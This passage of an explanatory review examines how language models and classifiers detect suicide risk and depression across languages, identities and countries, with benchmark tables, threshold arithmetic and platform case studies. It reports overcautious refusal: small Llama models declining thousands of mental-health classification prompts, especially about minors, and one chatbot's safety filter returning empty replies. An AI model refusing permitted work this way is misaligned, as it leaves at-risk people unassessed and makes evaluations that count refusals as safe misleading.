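| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.07 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.06 |
| Gemini 2 Flash | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.09 |
| R1, 14 billion parameters | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.15 |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.2, 11 billion | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.18 |
| Ministral, 8 billion | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
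| Best earlier classifier | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.79 | – |

The bottom row gives the best classifier result from each dataset's original paper. The strongest LLMs roughly matched these classifiers, which were trained on posts from the same datasets. This is good evidence that a large model can do the task in several languages without a labelled training set. The comparison is approximate because the test posts may differ, and some of these public datasets could have been in the LLMs' training text.

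The small open models did much worse. If the scores are for the suicidal class, flagging every Spanish tweet would beat Ministral's 0.21 as long as more than about 12 per cent of the tweets were suicidal. An organisation that runs a small model on its own computers to keep posts private therefore can't assume the model will perform like GPT-4o.

All seven models and the earlier classifier scored lowest in Spanish, even though Spanish has far more text online than Thai. The Spanish dataset is probably harder or its labels less consistent, so the differences between columns are weak evidence of how well the models handle each language.

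The prompt also affected the scores. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.81 in Thai with instructions alone and 0.95 with step-by-step reasoning. Adding five examples to the prompt lowered Gemma 2's score in Portuguese from 0.80 to 0.63. A developer who has no labelled posts in a language can't tell which prompt works best in it. The attention to emotion could also inflate the results if the non-suicidal tweets are mostly everyday chat.

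Raihan and colleagues also trained the four open models on the original datasets. Gemma 2's Arabic score rose from 0.73 with instructions alone to 0.88, but its Thai score fell from 0.76 to 0.75. In all four languages, R1 did no better after this training than with the step-by-step prompt.

The study had no English dataset, so it can't show whether the models do better in English. Models can still score low in English, however. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling and Mitigating Bias in Mental Health Analysis with Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4 to sort English Reddit posts from the C-SSRS set into its five categories. GPT-4's F1 averaged only 0.35 across prompts that attributed the text to different kinds of people, and 0.37 with three worked examples. The other nine LLMs they tested scored lower. Assigning one of five clinical categories is much harder than making a yes-or-no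 decision about a tweet, and this difference probably matters more than the language.

Newer models have replaced all seven that Raihan and colleagues tested. The newer models probably score higher, but the labels used to score them still record only what a tweet appears to express.

### Identical losses after translation

Raihan and colleagues write that translation hurt performance more in Spanish and Arabic than in Portuguese, Russian and Bengali, but their tables do not support this. With the step-by-step prompt, translation lowered GPT-4o's score by exactly 0.07 on all eight datasets and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's by exactly 0.06. They also write that Claude improved from 0.84 to 0.85 on Bengali, but the tables show a fall from 0.91 to 0.85.

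On the four suicide datasets, each of the seven models lost the same amount in every language. Separate measurements would be very unlikely to match like this, especially when translation quality varied so much. On a measure of how much meaning survived, where 1 is a perfect match, the Portuguese tweets scored 0.86 and the Spanish ones 0.36. The paper does not explain the pattern. The size of these losses is weak evidence until someone repeats the test or checks the models' individual answers.

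The test also doesn't show how well an LLM classifies posts that have been translated into English, because the models received text that had been translated into English and then back into its original language.

### The same posts in Chinese and English

Xu and Hu tested GPT-4o and Qwen3, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on the same material in English and Chinese. Both languages are plentiful online, so a shortage of training text is less likely to explain any difference. In one task, the models sorted English social media posts into four levels of depression severity, then did the same with Chinese translations of the posts and instructions.

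Accuracy hardly changed. It was 45 per cent in English and 43 per cent in Chinese for GPT-4o, and 45 and 42 per cent for Qwen3. But the errors shifted towards underestimating severity. GPT-4o underestimated 43 posts only in Chinese and 11 only in English. It overestimated 19 only in Chinese and 38 only in English. The change in its total number of errors was therefore

(43 − 11) + (19 − 38) = 32 − 19 = 13

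The 13 extra errors lowered accuracy by 1.3 percentage points, which implies a test set of about 1,000 posts. Switching to Chinese therefore made GPT-4o underestimate the severity of about 3 more posts in every 100. The effect was modest but strongest for moderate and severe depression, and most of it does not show up in plain accuracy. Qwen3 showed a similar pattern, with 46 posts underestimated only in Chinese and 17 only in English. GPT-3.5 also rated many severe cases as less severe when Skianis and colleagues translated posts into Greek.

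Because the shift varied with severity, a developer could not correct it for every post with a single adjustment for Chinese.

Xu and Hu suggest that Chinese prompts bring out the attitudes to mental illness found in Chinese text. As evidence, they gave the models questionnaires about stigma, including one that asks whether seeking psychological help would make a person feel inadequate or inferior. GPT-4o's average answer on that questionnaire rose from 2.33 out of 5 in English to 2.86 in Chinese. Both models also detected fewer stigmatising conversations in Chinese, with Qwen3's recall falling from 0.55 to 0.44 while its precision stayed at 0.93.

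These results fit the explanation but don't establish it, because nothing in the experiment shows that answers about stigma affect ratings of severity. Translation may also have made some posts sound milder. A second translation method gave broadly similar results, though the size of the effect varied. Pairing Chinese posts with English instructions, and English posts with Chinese instructions, would help separate the effect of the instructions from the effect of translating the posts. Because all the posts were originally in English, the study can't show how the models would rate Chinese people's own descriptions of depression.

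### Simulated patients

Xu and Abdullah (2026), in *Creating Multilingual Mental Health Dialogue Datasets*, looked at a possible way to produce data for languages that have little. They started with 12 personas, written descriptions of imaginary people with different levels of depression, and changed only the nationality and language to make American, Chinese, Indian and Bangladeshi versions of each. A model played each patient, and GPT-4o-mini interviewed it in English, Mandarin, Hindi or Bengali.

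Five LLMs then read the interviews in pairs and judged which patient was more depressed. The 12 personas make 66 pairs in each language. The table shows the percentage of correct choices, excluding ties.

| Judge | English | Mandarin | Hindi | Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 95 | 86 | 88 | 92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 94 | 85 | 83 | 91 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 8 billion | 98 | 85 | 67 | 63 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 89 | 80 | 73 | 71 |
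| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 84 | 76 | 65 | 45 |

Every judge did best in English. In Bengali, Llama did no better than guessing, which would be right half the time. Xu and Abdullah point out that they can't tell whether poorly written interviews or poor judging caused the low scores. But all five models judged the same interviews, and GPT-4o-mini put 92 per cent of the Bengali pairs in the right order, so those interviews must have contained clear signs of severity that the smaller models failed to use.

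The Mandarin results may have a different cause. The two strongest judges both did worse in Mandarin than in Bengali, although far more Mandarin text is available for training. Perhaps the simulated Chinese patients described their depression less clearly. The difference could also be due to chance. Each persona appears in 11 of the 66 pairs, so one confusing set of interviews could cause several errors.

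Leaving out ties exaggerates one of the English advantages. The published percentages imply that DeepSeek-R1 rated 10 pairs as tied in English and one in Mandarin. It chose the more depressed patient in 55 of the 66 pairs in each language. Even with ties counted, it did worse in the other two languages, choosing correctly in only 39 pairs in Hindi and 38 in Bengali.

No clinicians or native speakers checked the interviews, so even a high score doesn't show that they resemble the way depressed people speak in China, India or Bangladesh. A classifier trained on them could learn an American description of depression expressed in Bengali words.

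### Whether a stated country changes the answer

*Somatic in the East, Psychological in the West* tested how LLMs respond to a stated nationality. The researchers told each model to imagine, for example, a Japanese person with depression and choose one, three or five symptoms from a list of 14. Clinical research led them to expect more physical symptoms for Japanese, Chinese and Indian people than for Americans, Canadians and Australians.

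With English prompts, only 3 of 30 combinations of model and prompt matched the clinical pattern. When the models could choose several symptoms, the difference between East and West was usually only three to five percentage points. Fatigue and depressed mood were the most common choices overall. Prompts in Japanese, Chinese or Hindi brought the answers closer to the clinical pattern in 15 of the 30 combinations, the number expected by chance, and the average change was not statistically significant (p = 0.90).

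The models' failure to match the clinical pattern may not matter much for social media, since the Indian Reddit users in Rai and colleagues' study didn't match it either. The models' weak response to nationality is a greater concern. If telling a model that someone is British barely changes its answer, doing so won't correct its reading of "I might top myself." But the study that found this weak response asked about imaginary people, and a model might make better use of a writer's country when it has a real sentence to interpret.

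The models almost never chose suicidal ideas as a symptom. On a scale where 1 means choosing a symptom at every opportunity, suicidal ideas averaged 0.00 with English prompts and 0.06 with local-language prompts, compared with 0.62 and 0.64 for fatigue. The researchers suggest that safety training may suppress the subject. But the models could choose only five symptoms, and may also have left out suicidal ideas because fatigue and low mood are more typical of depression. The result does not mean that the models would overlook suicidal thoughts in a post.

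### The same post with a different stated identity

Another way to look for bias is to give a model the same post several times, changing only the description of its writer. Wang and colleagues did this with ten LLMs and eight English datasets. They made 60 versions of each test item with phrases such as "the text from a Black female youth". The descriptions covered race, gender, age, religion, nationality and sexuality.

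In one example from the paper, a model labels the writer of a post about a family's money problems as stressed. Its explanation mentions the conflict in the post but also the "additional stressors of being Black, female, and young", so the model has counted the description of the writer as evidence of stress.

The researchers measured how far error rates differed between the stated groups, on a scale where 0 means no difference. On the C-SSRS suicide-risk set, GPT-4 scored 25.8 and MentalRoBERTa, a much smaller model adapted to mental health text, scored 20.4. Their F1 scores were 0.35 and 0.33, respectively. These apparently large gaps are uncertain because the test set had only 100 items across five categories. In a typical category of about 20 items, one changed answer moves the error rate by five percentage points.

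Across all the datasets, larger LLMs tended to have smaller gaps. Models also performed more evenly across genders and ages than across religions and nationalities. The researchers then tried prompts meant to reduce bias, but not on the suicide data. The most effective was an instruction to check the answer for bias and adjust it. On a dataset about stress, this lowered GPT-4's gap only from 38.2 to 31.6, without reducing its F1.

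Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues (2025) used a similar method with newer models in *HALF*, a set of fairness tests for LLMs. They removed any clues to the writer's identity from each post, then added every combination of two genders, three age groups and three regions (Western, Arab and Asian). One of their two mental health tests uses SAD, a dataset of short messages about stress. The table shows F1 out of 100 without a stated identity, and the change when the prompt gave an age group.

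| Model | No stated identity | Minor | Adult | Senior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 | 67.3 | −2.1 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 64.6 | −1.4 | 0.0 | −0.1 |
| Llama, 3 billion | 60.5 | −35.5 | −1.9 | −1.7 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 59.8 | −34.7 | −6.5 | −6.0 |

Gender and region changed the larger models' F1 by less than 3 points in both mental health tests. The two Llama models' scores collapsed mainly because the models refused to answer, especially when the prompt mentioned a minor. The 3-billion-parameter model refused more than 6,200 times and the 8-billion-parameter model more than 9,900 times. A refusal gives no assessment of risk, so if a developer counts refusals as "not at risk", a model like this will miss many at-risk teenagers. Sending the refused posts to a human reader would avoid this.

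Age did not explain all of the difference. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model lost 16.6 points when the prompt described the writer as Arab and 11.0 when it described the writer as Western, even though both averages cover the same mix of ages.

HALF's summary scores can mislead because they rank each model against the others on the same test. GPT-4.1 received 0.10 out of 1 for fairness on the second mental health dataset, CAMS, where no stated identity lowered its F1 by more than 2.8 points. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model received a similar 0.12 on SAD, where its F1 fell by almost 35 points for minors. The average changes in F1 can also mislead, because a model could change its answers to many posts without affecting the average much.

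Mekky and colleagues describe SAD as a test of suicide-risk detection, but they prompt the model to identify sources of stress. In CAMS, the task is to identify the cause of someone's mental health problem. Neither task involves judging whether the writer is suicidal, so HALF's results are evidence about how LLMs respond to stated identities in mental health tasks generally.

### Stated identities and real writers

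Tests of this kind isolate the effect of a description. For two groups, A and B, they measure

recall on a set of posts attributed to A − recall on the same posts attributed to B

The gap that matters for people using a platform is

recall on posts by at-risk people in A − recall on posts by at-risk people in B

A model that ignored the description would score zero on the first measure but could still miss far more people in one group than in the other, because real members of the two groups write different posts. In the Facebook study of depression, even a model trained on Black users' own words barely predicted their depression scores. Putting the word "Black" in front of a white user's post does not reproduce that difficulty, and calling the writer Filipino does not add the Tagalog sentence in which a Filipino user might have expressed their worst distress.

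Social media posts also rarely state the writer's identity, such as race or age, although some people mention it and a company could add it from a user's profile. More often, a model has only indirect clues, such as dialect, place names or religious language. A model that ignores the explicit word "Nigerian" may still respond to those clues, and tests that change only the stated identity won't detect this.

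A model can also be right to change its answer when the stated identity changes. These datasets give each post one correct label, whoever the prompt says wrote it. A model that rated "I might top myself" as higher risk when told that the writer was British would therefore seem biased, although it would be interpreting the sentence correctly. It would pass the fairness test if it gave the same rating for both countries, but it would then misjudge the risk in one of them.

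## Decision thresholds, false alarms and missed people

Platforms usually act on scores above a fixed cut-off, or threshold. If a classifier gives one group lower scores than another, a single cut-off can miss most of the at-risk people in the lower-scoring group, even if the classifier ranks people equally well within each group.

### One cut-off for two groups

In this invented example, a classifier flags everyone who scores above 1.5. In group A, the scores of people who aren't at risk and those who are follow separate normal (bell-shaped) curves, with means of 0 and 2 respectively and a standard deviation of 1. In group B, every score is 1 lower, perhaps because the classifier learned from group A's idioms. Each group has 100,000 people, and 1 per cent of them are at risk.

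| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Recall | 69% | 31% |
| False-alarm rate | 6.7% | 0.6% |
| At-risk people found, out of 1,000 | 691 | 309 |
| False alarms among the other 99,000 | about 6,600 | about 600 |
| Precision | 9% | 33% |

AUC is the same because it compares people only with others in their own group. Precision is higher in group B, so a moderator who saw only the alerts might conclude that the classifier worked better there. The best model in the seven-country depression study similarly had higher precision but lower recall in the Global South.

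Most alerts in both groups are false because few people are at risk. If the share at risk in group A were 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 100, precision would fall from 9 per cent to 1 per cent.

The same score also means different things in the two groups. For someone with a score of s, the odds of being at risk are

group A: e^(2s − 2) / 99

group B: e^(2s) / 99

At the cut-off of 1.5, this gives a probability of being at risk of 2.7 per cent in group A and 17 per cent in group B. A person in group B therefore needs a much higher probability of being at risk before the classifier flags them. Flagging someone at 2.7 per cent makes sense if missing a person at risk is at least 36 times as bad as a false alarm, while flagging someone at 17 per cent makes sense if it is at least 5 times as bad. Whoever set the single cut-off has, perhaps without noticing, treated missing someone in group B as much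 less serious than missing someone in group A.

A higher cut-off widens the relative gap between the groups. At a cut-off of 3, which a platform might use for calling the emergency services, the classifier would find about 159 at-risk people in group A and 23 in group B, a ratio of about 7 to 1, up from about 2 to 1 at the lower cut-off.

### What separate thresholds would repair

A cut-off of 0.5 would raise recall for group B to 69 per cent. The classifier would find about 380 more at-risk people but produce 6,000 more false alarms, or about 16 for each extra person found.

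A developer can achieve the same result through recalibration, by converting each group's scores into accurate probabilities and then flagging everyone above 2.7 per cent. Dividing the scores by a constant corrected most of the overconfidence in Pall and Yadav's audit, but it wouldn't work here because group B's scores need 1 added to them.

Neither method helps if the scores separate people poorly. In a hypothetical group C, people not at risk have a mean score of 0 and those at risk have a mean of only 1. At a cut-off of 1.5, recall is 31 per cent, the same as in group B, but the AUC is 0.76. Lowering the cut-off to 0.5 would again find 691 people, but with about 30,500 false alarms. The depression models that barely worked for Black Facebook users had a problem more like group C's. No threshold can help people who never write about their suicidal thoughts.

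Separate thresholds for each group also can't equalise every measure when the groups differ in the share of people at risk. With group A's recall and false-alarm rate, precision is 9 per cent if 1 per cent of people are at risk and 24 per cent if 3 per cent are. A developer who equalises precision must accept unequal recall or false-alarm rates.

The main objection to separate thresholds is that two people could write the same words and be treated differently because of their race, sex or nationality, which may be illegal in some places. Supporters can reply that a single threshold already treats people with the same risk differently. But a lower threshold for group B would also subject thousands more of its members to scrutiny, which they may have good reason to fear.

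To set separate thresholds for demographic groups, a platform would also need to know who belongs to each group. Recording race creates a sensitive database, and guessing it from people's posts, as Aguirre and colleagues had to, produces errors. Separate thresholds for each language are easier to defend because a platform can detect a post's language without guessing anything about its writer, but they would not help Nigerians who post in English.

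Setting a threshold also requires data. To measure a recall of 69 per cent to within 10 percentage points, a developer needs about 80 people known to be at risk. If 1 per cent of users are at risk, finding them by random sampling would require assessing about 8,000 users.

### Suicide detection on Facebook and Instagram

An early version of Facebook's suicide-risk classifier raised too many false alarms for reviewers to use, according to *How Facebook AI Helps Suicide Prevention* (Card, 2018). Typical mistakes included flagging sentences such as "I have so much homework I want to kill myself". The developers improved the classifier by changing the non-suicidal training examples from all other posts to posts that people had reported as worrying but trained reviewers had judged safe. These are harder to distinguish from suicidal posts than the everyday teenage chat in SDD.

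The system also scores friends' comments. Facebook (2018) says that "Are you OK?" is a strong sign that friends are taking a post seriously, and that comments such as "Tell me where you are" tend to appear when someone is in imminent danger. Someone whose friends reply privately, or don't recognise the danger, may therefore get a lower score.

The time and day of a post also matter. Card mentions Sundays, "when the workweek looms", as a common time for thoughts of suicide. She doesn't say whether the model adjusts for Egypt and Saudi Arabia, where the working week starts on Sunday.

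If a post scores high enough, it goes to a reviewer, who can offer the writer helpline numbers or, in serious cases, contact local authorities. Facebook said in 2018 that it used both single-language and multilingual classifiers, and that some languages had more training data than others. For languages with little data, it relied on a shared embedding space. This can make all the scores in one language too low, which puts its speakers in the same position as group B. Facebook did not publish recall figures for any language.

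Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, now says on its *Suicide prevention* page that it can use machine learning to get people help "in many countries". The page doesn't list the countries or languages, or give accuracy figures by group.

### Where the system does not fully run

Facebook's *Getting Our Community Help in Real Time* (2017) announced the software's first expansion beyond the United States, which excluded the European Union. The EU got a partial version three years later. Mosseri (2020), in *An important step towards better protecting our community in Europe*, wrote that the software could make posts about suicide or self-harm less visible there, and remove those it classified with very high confidence as breaking the rules. It could not send posts to reviewers, who might have offered help, because the company was still discussing privacy and other concerns with regulators.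 Britain had the same restriction until April 2022. An update to Mosseri's article that month confirmed that the restriction still applied in the EU.

The restriction could matter a great deal, because in the United States automated detection found more than 80 per cent of the accounts that the company referred to local organisations and emergency services between August and October 2020. The share missed in Europe could be smaller, since friends might later have reported some of the people whom automated detection would have found.

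The EU rules may have eased since then. Meta says in its *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) that its technology moves high-severity posts, including those about suicide, up the review queue. It doesn't specify whether these include posts that only the software has found. Facebook groups may be a separate gap. Tech Policy Press quotes a risk assessment in which Meta says that legal restrictions prevent it from using classifiers to look for suicide and self-injury content there. People often seek support in such groups, much as they do in r/SuicideWatch.

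### What Meta's error rates leave out

Meta publishes one error rate by language for the EU, the share of automated actions on Facebook posts that it later reversed. In the first half of 2025, this was 5.9 per cent for Slovenian, 10.7 per cent for English, 20.6 per cent for Spanish and 23.1 per cent for Italian. The figures cover every kind of rule violation, including spam and nudity, and depend partly on how often people appeal. They don't measure missed posts. A language can have few reversals because the software is accurate or because it rarely flags anything, as in group B.

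For suicide and self-injury, the same publication reports that Meta automatically made 22,643 posts less visible, received 4,784 complaints about such decisions and lifted the restriction in 3,285 cases, or 69 per cent of the complaints. The overall error rate was probably much lower, because people are more likely to appeal against mistakes and some complaints concerned earlier decisions. There is no matching count of at-risk people the software missed.

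Companies' own descriptions are also weak evidence that their safeguards work. The Knight-Georgetown Institute compared what Meta and TikTok had told EU regulators with internal documents from American lawsuits, and found significant gaps between the safeguards the companies described and how well those safeguards worked.

### Schools and parents

Programs such as Gaggle and GoGuardian Beacon scan what pupils write on school accounts or devices and alert staff to possible self-harm. Independent figures on how their recall varies with pupils' race or language seem to be lacking.

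Bloom and colleagues' study of teenagers' phones gives a rough idea of how many false alarms such a program might raise. The teenagers were already at elevated risk, but only about 1 in 13 of the entries that the word list flagged expressed the writer's own genuine, current suicidal thoughts or behaviour. The share would probably be lower among ordinary pupils, although commercial software may recognise jokes better than a word list does.

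Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* (2026) describes a similar system for conversations with the Meta AI chatbot. If a chat suggests that a teenager may be at risk, Meta alerts any parent who supervises the teenager's Instagram account. A person reviews every flagged chat first. When the teenager's intent is ambiguous, Meta still alerts the parent, deliberately accepting more false alarms to miss fewer teenagers.

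In July 2026 the alerts were available in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, and Meta planned to extend them worldwide by the end of the year. It did not say which languages the detector covered or how well it worked in them.

### Crisis detection in chatbots

A chatbot has to recognise a crisis and respond to it in the same conversation. OpenAI told Euronews (2025) that it trained ChatGPT to encourage suicidal users to contact professionals, and that it was developing automated tools to detect distress. In 2026 it added a way for users to connect with someone they trust, but a person in crisis may struggle to set it up (Chatterjee, 2026, *NPR looked for ChatGPT's new crisis feature. It's hard to find*).

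The non-profit research organisation Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations with 77 versions of AI models released between May 2024 and July 2026. The newer models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, and they directed people to human support more often. They did worse when the distress was less direct, and some still helped with creative writing about suicide when details suggested that it was about the user. If this weakness extends to other indirect expressions of distress, it could affect some groups more than others, since the Indian and South African Twitter users in De Choudhury's study wrote less about death and self-destruction than the Western users did.

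Researchers at Wrocław Medical University tested 29 specialised apps, and none met their criteria for an adequate response to suicide risk, according to Science in Poland's *Mental health chatbots fail to respond adequately to suicide risk*.

### Recognising distress but leaving out a step

*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, October 2026) tested 25 language models on 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the users' messages and set 6,901 criteria for good replies. Some criteria covered whether the model recognised the crisis, and others whether it directed the user to a particular source of help or safety step. Three AI models judged the replies by majority vote, and their verdicts agreed well with clinicians' ratings.

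The models met every recognition criterion in 36,337 of the scored conversations, about 68 per cent of those in which the researchers could measure both recognition and referral. In 35.3 per cent of these 36,337 conversations, the model missed at least one resource step the clinicians had specified. The rate ranged from 15.9 per cent for the best model to 69.6 per cent for the worst.

Rein and colleagues examined a random sample of 200 conversations with a missed step and found that 77 per cent still named a crisis line or emergency service. In another 12.5 per cent, the model had offered help earlier but left it out of its final reply. Only 5.5 per cent offered no route to human help at all, which would be about 2 per cent of all the conversations in which the model fully recognised the crisis. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) therefore overstates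 the findings when it summarises them as chatbots frequently failing to refer users to resources.

One model's safety filter had a more serious fault. It returned nothing in 7.5 per cent of conversations, including 34.2 per cent of those with an escalating pattern, where people became agitated, but only 0.8 per cent of those about planning suicide. A test that counted refusals as safe would have given the model a better score for these empty responses.

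The models scored almost the same on conversations with users under 18 (0.707 out of 1) as on those with adults (0.710). Clinicians wrote both sets of conversations, so the scores don't show how the models would respond to slang that teenagers actually use.

Every conversation was in English, and the criteria assumed that the user could reach American crisis services. The study therefore can't show whether a chatbot would recognise distress in Tagalog or give someone in Lagos a number that works there. Some countries have no helpline to recommend. LifeLine International (2026) estimates that helplines operate in 138 countries, which are home to almost two-thirds of the world's population.

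### What each kind of error costs

When a classifier misses someone, the only chance to help them may be lost. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a 29-year-old American woman who told the chatbot about her suicidal thoughts but not her therapist, her parents or her best friend. She later died. Nobody can know whether an alert would have saved her, but the people around her had no chance to respond to what she had written.

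A false alarm can also do serious harm if it brings the police. *AI-based Suicide Alerts and Self-harm Surveillance* quotes Joshua Skorburg and Phoebe Friesen, who count 1,362 people with mental health issues killed by American police between 2015 and August 2020, 23 per cent of all those police killed in that time. These deaths followed encounters of every kind, so they don't measure the danger of a visit prompted by a classifier. They are still a good reason to require much stronger evidence before calling the police than before showing someone a helpline number.

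Score shifts can also expose some groups to more unnecessary police visits than others. Black users would face more of these visits if a suicide-risk classifier gave them higher scores just for using "I" more often, as a depression model trained on white Facebook users might.

Even a correct alert can expose someone to prosecution where attempting suicide is a crime, as it was in Nigeria throughout the 2010s. Meta says it made more than 19,000 referrals to emergency services worldwide in the year before its July 2026 announcement, but it doesn't explain what its staff do in countries with such laws or say how many of the people referred were in danger.

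An alert can also expose other private matters a teenager has written about, such as their sexuality or abuse by the parent who receives the message. In MPR News' *Facebook increasingly reliant on A.I. to predict suicide risk* (2018), the legal scholar Mason Marks warns that fear of a police visit could stop people from talking openly about suicide. That would also lower the classifier's recall among everyone at risk.

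In the same article, Facebook's Antigone Davis argues that publishing too much about how the system works could help people game it. That may justify keeping the warning signs secret, but it is a much weaker reason to withhold the system's recall for each language, because publishing those figures would reveal little about how to avoid detection.

### The case for using imperfect classifiers

Automated detection can reach people whom nobody reports. Facebook introduced it because friends often failed to report worrying posts or did so too late. Hours can matter in a crisis, and in 2017 the company said that the reports its software marked as urgent reached local authorities twice as fast as others. The comparison doesn't prove that the software caused the whole difference, because reviewers might have acted faster on the most alarming posts anyway.

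In *Artificial Intelligence and Suicide Prevention*, the International Association for Suicide Prevention says that AI tools may also help people who have little access to care. But it raises concerns about safety and equity in low- and middle-income countries, where regulation and local evidence may be limited.

A classifier that works less well for one group can still benefit that group. In the invented example, it finds 309 at-risk people in group B who would be missed without it. 600 false alarms may be acceptable if a trained person reviews each alert and the usual response is an offer of support.

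This argument is weaker if the classifier also affects people whom others have already reported. Meta uses AI to decide the order in which reviewers see reported posts. If the scores in one language are too low, a person who writes in it could wait longer for help even after a friend has reported their post.

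## Representative data and other remedies

The usual proposal for closing these gaps is to train and test classifiers on data from a wider range of people. This helps when a classifier fails because it has seen too little of a group's writing. For example, a classifier can learn that "I might top myself" means "I might kill myself" in Britain if it is trained on enough reliably labelled British posts, but changing its threshold won't teach it this. Data from more varied groups are scarce. *From Pre-trained Models to Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of psychological uses of AI, notes that most public datasets for detecting mental illness come from English-language social media or from North American and European patients.

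More varied training data can't solve every problem. A depression model trained on Black Facebook users' posts still barely predicted Black users' depression scores, and even a varied dataset leaves out what people don't write down.

### What a dataset should represent

A dataset can represent a country, a platform's users or the people at risk, which are very different populations. A sample that matched a country's population would include many people over 75, few of whom post on Reddit. Such a sample would help a health ministry estimate what share of all suicidal people a classifier could reach.

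A platform needs a random sample of its own users to estimate how many of its alerts will be false, because precision and calibration depend on the share of users at risk. But if 1 per cent of users are at risk, a random sample of 1,000 will contain only about ten of them, too few to measure recall. Measuring recall requires a large sample of people at risk, which can't be used to estimate false alarms.

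A representative sample is hard to draw because nobody has a list of people at risk. Sampling from clinics leaves out people who never seek help, and sampling from forums leaves out those who never post. The right sample also depends on the outcome being predicted. Women report more suicidal thoughts and behaviour, while men die by suicide more often, so a sample of people with suicidal ideation would contain a larger share of women than a sample of people who died by suicide.

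García-Martínez and colleagues checked whether the people, inputs and outcomes in their 18 studies were suitable for judging suicide risk among social media users. They had serious concerns about 14 studies and few concerns about two. A common reason for concern was that the people in the data differed from ordinary users.

Even a perfectly representative sample contains few people from small groups. *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size* gives an example from hospital data on acute kidney injury. A random sample of 511 patients, the minimum that a standard calculation recommended, would include about 370 white, 40 Black and 13 Asian patients. To compare groups, researchers have to recruit extra people from the small ones, then weight the results when estimating figures for the whole population.

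### How many people each group needs

To measure a recall of p to within a margin of d, with 95 per cent confidence, a researcher needs about

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / d²

people who are truly at risk. For a recall near 0.8 and a margin of 5 percentage points, this is

3.84 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.05² = 246

All 246 must belong to the group in question, but the Maryland dataset has expert ratings for only 245 users in total, across all risk levels.

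A much smaller sample gives a very imprecise estimate of recall. With only 15 depressed Nigerians in the seven-country study, the true recall for that group could be between about 15 and 58 per cent.

Comparing groups requires more people. With 246 at-risk people in each of two groups, the margin on the difference in recall is about 7 points. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference between recalls of 0.8 and 0.7, a researcher needs about 290 at-risk people in each group. A 5-point margin for every combination of two sexes, four racial groups and three age groups would require 24 × 246 = 5,904 at-risk people.

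Finding enough at-risk people is the most laborious part of collecting representative data. If 1 per cent of a group is at risk, finding 246 such people by random sampling means assessing about 24,600 of the group's members. If the group makes up 8 per cent of a platform's users and the platform doesn't know who belongs to it, about 307,500 users must be assessed.

Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, cite a rule of thumb that estimating AUC requires at least 100 people with the outcome and 100 without it, and that a calibration curve requires at least 200 of each. They treat the rule as a starting point because the right number depends on the model and the setting. They also simulated 100 tests of a perfectly calibrated covid-19 model, each on 100 patients. Among patients with a predicted risk below 5 per cent, the observed rate ranged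 from about 0 to 30 per cent across the tests. A test of that size in a minority group could easily make a sound model look dangerous, or the reverse.

Pooled accuracy hides such groups because it is an average weighted by group size. If a group makes up 3 per cent of the at-risk people, a 50-point fall in its recall lowers overall recall by only 1.5 points, well within the 5-point margin of error of a test on 246 people. Training a model to minimise average error has the same bias, because a one-point improvement on 90 per cent of the data reduces that error more than a five-point improvement on the other 10 per cent.

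Separate results for each group can mislead too. *KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026) tested an audit procedure on simulated patients. The paper points out that an audit may find no gap because none exists, because it examined the wrong features, or because the group was too small, and that the output looks the same in each case. Auditors should therefore report the smallest gap they could have detected. Setting a separate threshold for each group narrowed the gap in error rates in all 48 simulation runs, while recalibrating each group's scores narrowed it in only 19.

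### Basing predictions on symptoms

Some remedies change what the classifier learns from the data it already has. In *Improving the Generalizability of Depression Detection by Leveraging Clinical Questionnaires* (2022), Nguyen, Yates and colleagues tried to block shortcuts by restricting the information used for the final prediction. They first trained nine detectors, one for each symptom group in the PHQ-9, on posts containing phrases such as "can't sleep", filtering out posts that were cheerful, hypothetical, negated or about someone else. A second model then predicted whether a user was depressed from each post's nine symptom scores, without access to its words.

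They compared this with an ordinary BERT model on three Reddit datasets. RSDD and eRisk contain users who reported a depression diagnosis, while TRT contains members of r/depression and, for comparison, users of the general forum r/AskReddit. The table shows AUC when the researchers trained on one dataset and tested on another. The model in the last column used the nine symptom scores plus a tenth that could represent anything.

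| Training data → test data | BERT | Symptom scores | Symptom scores plus one free score |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRT → eRisk | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| TRT → RSDD | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| RSDD → eRisk | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| RSDD → TRT | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| eRisk → RSDD | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| eRisk → TRT | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.84 |

Across the six transfers, the average AUC was 0.80 for BERT and 0.83 for the symptom model, and two transfers account for the whole gain. When tested on the dataset they were trained on, the symptom model averaged 0.88 and BERT 0.93. The last column supports the idea that the restriction blocks shortcuts, because a single free score raised AUC on TRT from 0.92 to 0.95 but cut it on RSDD from 0.78 to 0.59.

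The gains in F1 were larger, but they partly reflect the choice of threshold. When the researchers trained on TRT and tested on eRisk, BERT and the symptom model ranked users about equally well, yet BERT's F1 was 0.15 and the symptom model's was 0.41. A better threshold for BERT might have closed much of that gap.

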